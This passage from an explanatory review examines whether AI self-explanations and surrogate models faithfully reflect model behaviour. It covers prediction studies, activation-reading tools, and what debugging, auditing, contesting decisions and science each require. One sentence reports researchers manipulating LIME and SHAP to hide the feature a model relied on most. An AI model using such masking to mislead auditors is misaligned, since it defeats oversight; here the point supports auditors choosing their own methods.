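Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with people. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the accuracy gain is roughly 15 more correct answers and could well be due to chance.

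The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct guess. One person read that delivering mail is less dangerous than some other jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

Language models acting as judges gained much more from the same kinds of explanation, about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may have come from the judges answering more often. They could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one type of question. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that refusals counted as errors. The model judge's predictions also matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so Mayne and colleagues' results with model predictors may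 not apply to people.

The benefit also depends on how much the predictor already knows. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave strong language models the full transcript of a conversation and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change how another model behaved. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

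Some predictors could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations: sparse autoencoders, a system that describes activations in prose, or a system that answers questions about them. Predictors with any of these tools did no better than those with only the transcript, and this held for predictors from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The prose descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

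The tools' outputs could be true despite this result, because an explanation can be true and still add nothing to what a capable reader would work out from the conversation. An unfaithful explanation can also help people predict when a model is right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlighted text had no influence on those answers. Researchers therefore need evidence other than prediction tests to show that an explanation is faithful.

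### What each purpose requires

Sullivan recommends deciding what an explanation is for before asking how closely it must match the model. A developer looking for bugs can accept some false leads, because they can usually check each one on the original model. Fleisher discusses a case from Ribeiro and colleagues in which LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A developer could confirm this by editing the snow out of the pictures. Sullivan thinks an explanation that is only probably right may be good enough for finding bugs.

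Developers need fidelity on the cases the model gets wrong, and Trepan's promoter tree had low fidelity on those cases. Rudin warns that a surrogate leaves developers with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. They can tell which model produced a strange output by running the original on the same input, but they have to remember to do so.

An auditor often has to show that a model does not do something, such as use race. A surrogate that doesn't use race is no evidence that the model doesn't, so the auditor needs to test the original model directly. The company under audit may also prefer a flattering explanation. Sullivan cites an experiment in which researchers kept LIME and SHAP from revealing the feature that mattered most. It is therefore safer for the auditor to choose the method and the test inputs. An auditor who can't query the model can still use a surrogate to decide what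 to investigate, but not to rule out a problem.

Explanations must meet the strictest standard when people use them to contest decisions, because average fidelity is irrelevant to someone who wants to know about a single case. Fleisher generally defends idealisation, but he accepts that the reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan must be true. A lender that cites low income when the decision rested on something else has not respected the applicant's right to an explanation.

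A person contesting a decision may also need details that a good summary would leave out. Rudin notes that typing errors are common in COMPAS forms. If each of 130 entries had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. A short surrogate could describe the usual pattern correctly but omit the mistyped entry, so the defendant would never find the error. Knowing what the model leaves out can matter just as much. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

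An applicant who only wants a better result next time needs to know which changes would reverse the decision. A surrogate that is right about those changes is enough, even if it works nothing like the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue for interactive explanations partly because people want to ask about their own circumstances. Applicant B, for instance, could have asked about borrowing another $2,000.

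Scientists who use a model to learn about the world also need the model to be right about the world. Sullivan treats this as a separate question from whether the surrogate is right about the model. A scientist may even prefer a surrogate that disagrees with the model, if the disagreements correct the model's mistakes. Zhou called this goal "rule extraction using neural networks". But only new observations or experiments can show whether the surrogate is right where the two disagree.
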